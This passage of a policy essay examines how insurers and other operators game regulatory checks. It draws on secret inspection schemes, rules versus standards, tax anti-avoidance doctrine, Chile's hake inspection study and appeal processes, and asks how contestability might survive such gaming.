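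This is a weakness when the operator is a large company. An insurer that undergoes hundreds of such tests can expect good and bad luck to even out, so it may stop phoning altogether if letters are slightly cheaper. Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy also does worse than a published scheme when the worker has no private knowledge to exploit or the employer doesn't care much about balance between the tasks. In their model, the employer has to pay the worker extra for bearing the risk.

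The regulator could create a dislike of risk by making fines rise steeply with the number of missing hours. If the fine were $10 times the square of the missing hours, neglecting the phone would cost $50,000 on average, while an equal split would cost $25,000. But a published rule with steep fines for both tasks would have the same effect, so the coin's only benefit would be that the regulator wouldn't have to check both.

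The main objection to secret criteria is that people should be able to find out what the law requires in time to comply with it. Examinations largely meet this objection because the syllabus is public, even though the questions aren't. A regulator could likewise publish all of an insurer's duties and keep secret only which ones it will test in a given year. Keeping the duties secret would be much harder to justify, since a conscientious insurer could then break the law with no way of knowing.

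This secrecy should also not extend to patients, who need the insurer's reasons to prepare a challenge. Cofone and Strandburg would let an operator claim that disclosure leads to gaming, but would let others rebut the claim. They would also give different people different information, for example by publishing error rates but showing the code only to regulators. If a system were much less accurate for one social group, or made far more errors in one direction than the other, they would presume that the operator must disclose more.

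### Broad duties and tax avoidance

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what counts as compliance, from standards, which leave more for a judge or official to decide afterwards. "Spend ten minutes on each file" is a rule, and "review each file properly" is a standard. An insurer can design a practice that barely satisfies a rule, but this is harder with a standard because its exact boundary isn't fixed. Ederer and colleagues cite the tax scholar David Weisbach, who argues that vagueness reduces gaming of tax law, and Robert Scott and George Triantis, who make a similar argument about contracts.

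Courts have long dealt with this in tax cases. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a US Supreme Court case, a taxpayer trying to pay less tax had moved shares into a newly created company, dissolved it within days and sold the shares. The steps matched the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation. The court still ruled against the taxpayer, because the new company had no business purpose and the transaction wasn't the kind the statute was meant to cover.

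Congress put a related test into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, adopted in 2013, targets arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

A similar duty for insurers might forbid any arrangement that ends payment without a proper assessment of what the patient needs. Insurers could then no longer avoid the rule by renaming the cut-off a "planning date". A judge could also decide that reading a one-page summary and signing isn't a proper assessment, so the duty might rule out the cursory review that none of the loophole closures in the four-policy example prevented.

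Tax cases show that a broad duty can defeat a scheme that satisfies the detailed rules, but they don't show how many schemes such a duty deters. Evidence from Ecuador also shows the importance of checking. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) cites a study by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal of what happened when Ecuador's tax authority got better information about firms' revenues. The firms reported more revenue but offset it by overstating their costs, so their tax bills didn't change. A broad duty to report honestly would have made little difference unless somebody also checked the costs.

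Standards are also expensive to apply. The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so they are better for situations that come up often. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to draft and $10 per case to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to draft and $500 per case to apply. Over ten years with 1,000 cases a year, the rule costs $1.1 million and the standard $5.1 million. But if operators keep getting around the rule and the government has to redraft it every two years, the rule also costs $5.1 million. Frequent gaming therefore makes standards more attractive, even for routine decisions.

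Insurers would probably ask for guidance, and could fairly say that they need to know what a proper assessment involves before they hire staff. If the regulator answered that ten minutes and a written summary would do, it would turn the standard back into a rule. Insurers could also settle any case likely to produce an unwelcome ruling, as Galanter's argument predicts. Britain has an independent panel whose opinions on tax arrangements offer some certainty without promising that any particular set of steps will always be safe.

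A vague standard is easier to defend when it applies to an organisation with its own lawyers. If a benefits office applied an equally vague standard to claimants, many would have no way to tell what they had to do.

### How fast operators and rule-makers adapt

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak show how people learn to get around a check that stays the same. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. Working with the government, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly varied how often inspectors visited market stalls and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. They also sent researchers posing as customers to see whether vendors would still sell hake.

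Inspections reduced illegal fish sales, but those on a predictable schedule lost some of their effect as vendors moved sales to other days and markets. Frequent inspections also worked less well than infrequent ones. Many vendors sold the fish from hiding places, and with each visit they learned more about where inspectors looked.

Their model explains how this can happen. Suppose a vendor earns $20 by selling hake and expects a 20% chance of an inspection, with a fine of $200. Selling openly loses $20 on average. Hiding the fish costs $3 and at first avoids half of the fines, so the vendor still expects to lose $3. After several more visits, the vendor knows the inspectors' habits, avoids 80% of the fines and expects to gain $9, although neither the fine nor the number of inspections has changed.

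One drawback of reviewing more refusals is that every review could teach an insurer what reviewers tend to miss. Reviewers who varied their questions would give away less. The government could also try to rely less on inspections. In Chile, a campaign asking customers not to buy hake in September achieved two-thirds of the gains of the most effective inspections, and the Chilean government chose to expand it.

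The Chilean vendors adapted within weeks. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also mention a scheme in India to penalise absent nurses, which worked at first, but health officials had made it completely ineffective within 18 months. Rule-makers are usually slower. American agencies still use the four-fifths rule from 1978, and the EU is still negotiating changes to data protection rules that took effect in 2018. Australia's government continued Robodebt for more than two years after a tribunal member first rejected its method. These examples involve different rules in different countries, so they don't show how much faster operators are in general.

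Revising rules on a schedule would shorten the time that loopholes stay open. Suppose a new rule prevents 80 of every 100 wrongful refusals for the first 18 months, until insurers find a way round it, and only 20 of every 100 after that. If the government rewrites the rule every five years, it prevents an average of 38 of every 100, compared with 65 if the government rewrites it every two years. Each rewrite would also make insurers pay to change their systems and give them another chance to lobby. An insurer that found a loophole just before a scheduled revision might wait until afterwards to use it.

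The example also assumes that the people rewriting the rule know how insurers got round it. Random samples and appeals could each supply part of this information. Suppose a new fault affects 100 of an insurer's 10,000 refusals. A random sample of 150 would contain one or two of these cases, which reviewers could easily mistake for isolated errors. If 18% of the affected patients appealed, reviewers would have 18 letters describing the same fault. But they couldn't tell from the letters how many other patients it affected. If only 2% appealed, they would have just two letters.

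Appeal letters also have to reach someone who can change the rule, and most go no further than the insurer. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* covers insurance that Americans buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. It reports that patients took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer, only 4% of the internal appeals that insurers had turned down. A regulator that wanted to use appeals to revise the rule would need the reasons people gave, as well as the number of appeals and reversals.

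### Reasons that nobody foresaw

Those reasons are also the best grounds for thinking contestability can last. An insurer can study a ratio, a time limit or a list of required documents and find the cheapest way to satisfy it, but it can't do the same with an appeal in which patients may raise anything relevant. The bus driver's appeal depends on a death in the spring that the software's designers never thought to ask about. Thousands of other patients know similar facts about their own lives, and some will think of arguments nobody has made. The cheapest way for the insurer to prepare for all these appeals may be to assess each patient properly.

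Challengers can also look for weaknesses in an operator's tactics. For example, Deanna Amato's claim for interest allowed the Robodebt case to continue after the government had given up the debt. In tax law, American courts still rely on the 1935 *Gregory* decision, although Congress has rewritten the tax code several times since.

The best counterargument is that an insurer only has to predict whether patients will appeal, not what they will argue. If it pays everyone who appeals, an original argument wins the same $10,000 as a weak one, and no outside reviewer hears it. However open the hearing is, the deadline, form and waiting time are fixed, and the insurer can learn how many people each one discourages from appealing.

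Listening to unexpected reasons also takes time, which organisations with many cases try to save. Credit bureaus reduced consumers' letters to short codes, and a reason that nobody foresaw is unlikely to have a code. Random review would bring some quiet patients' cases to an outsider, but investigators had no interview with the worker in about half of the unemployment denials they sampled. If only the bus driver knows about the spouse's death, a reviewer who never speaks to the driver will probably uphold the refusal.
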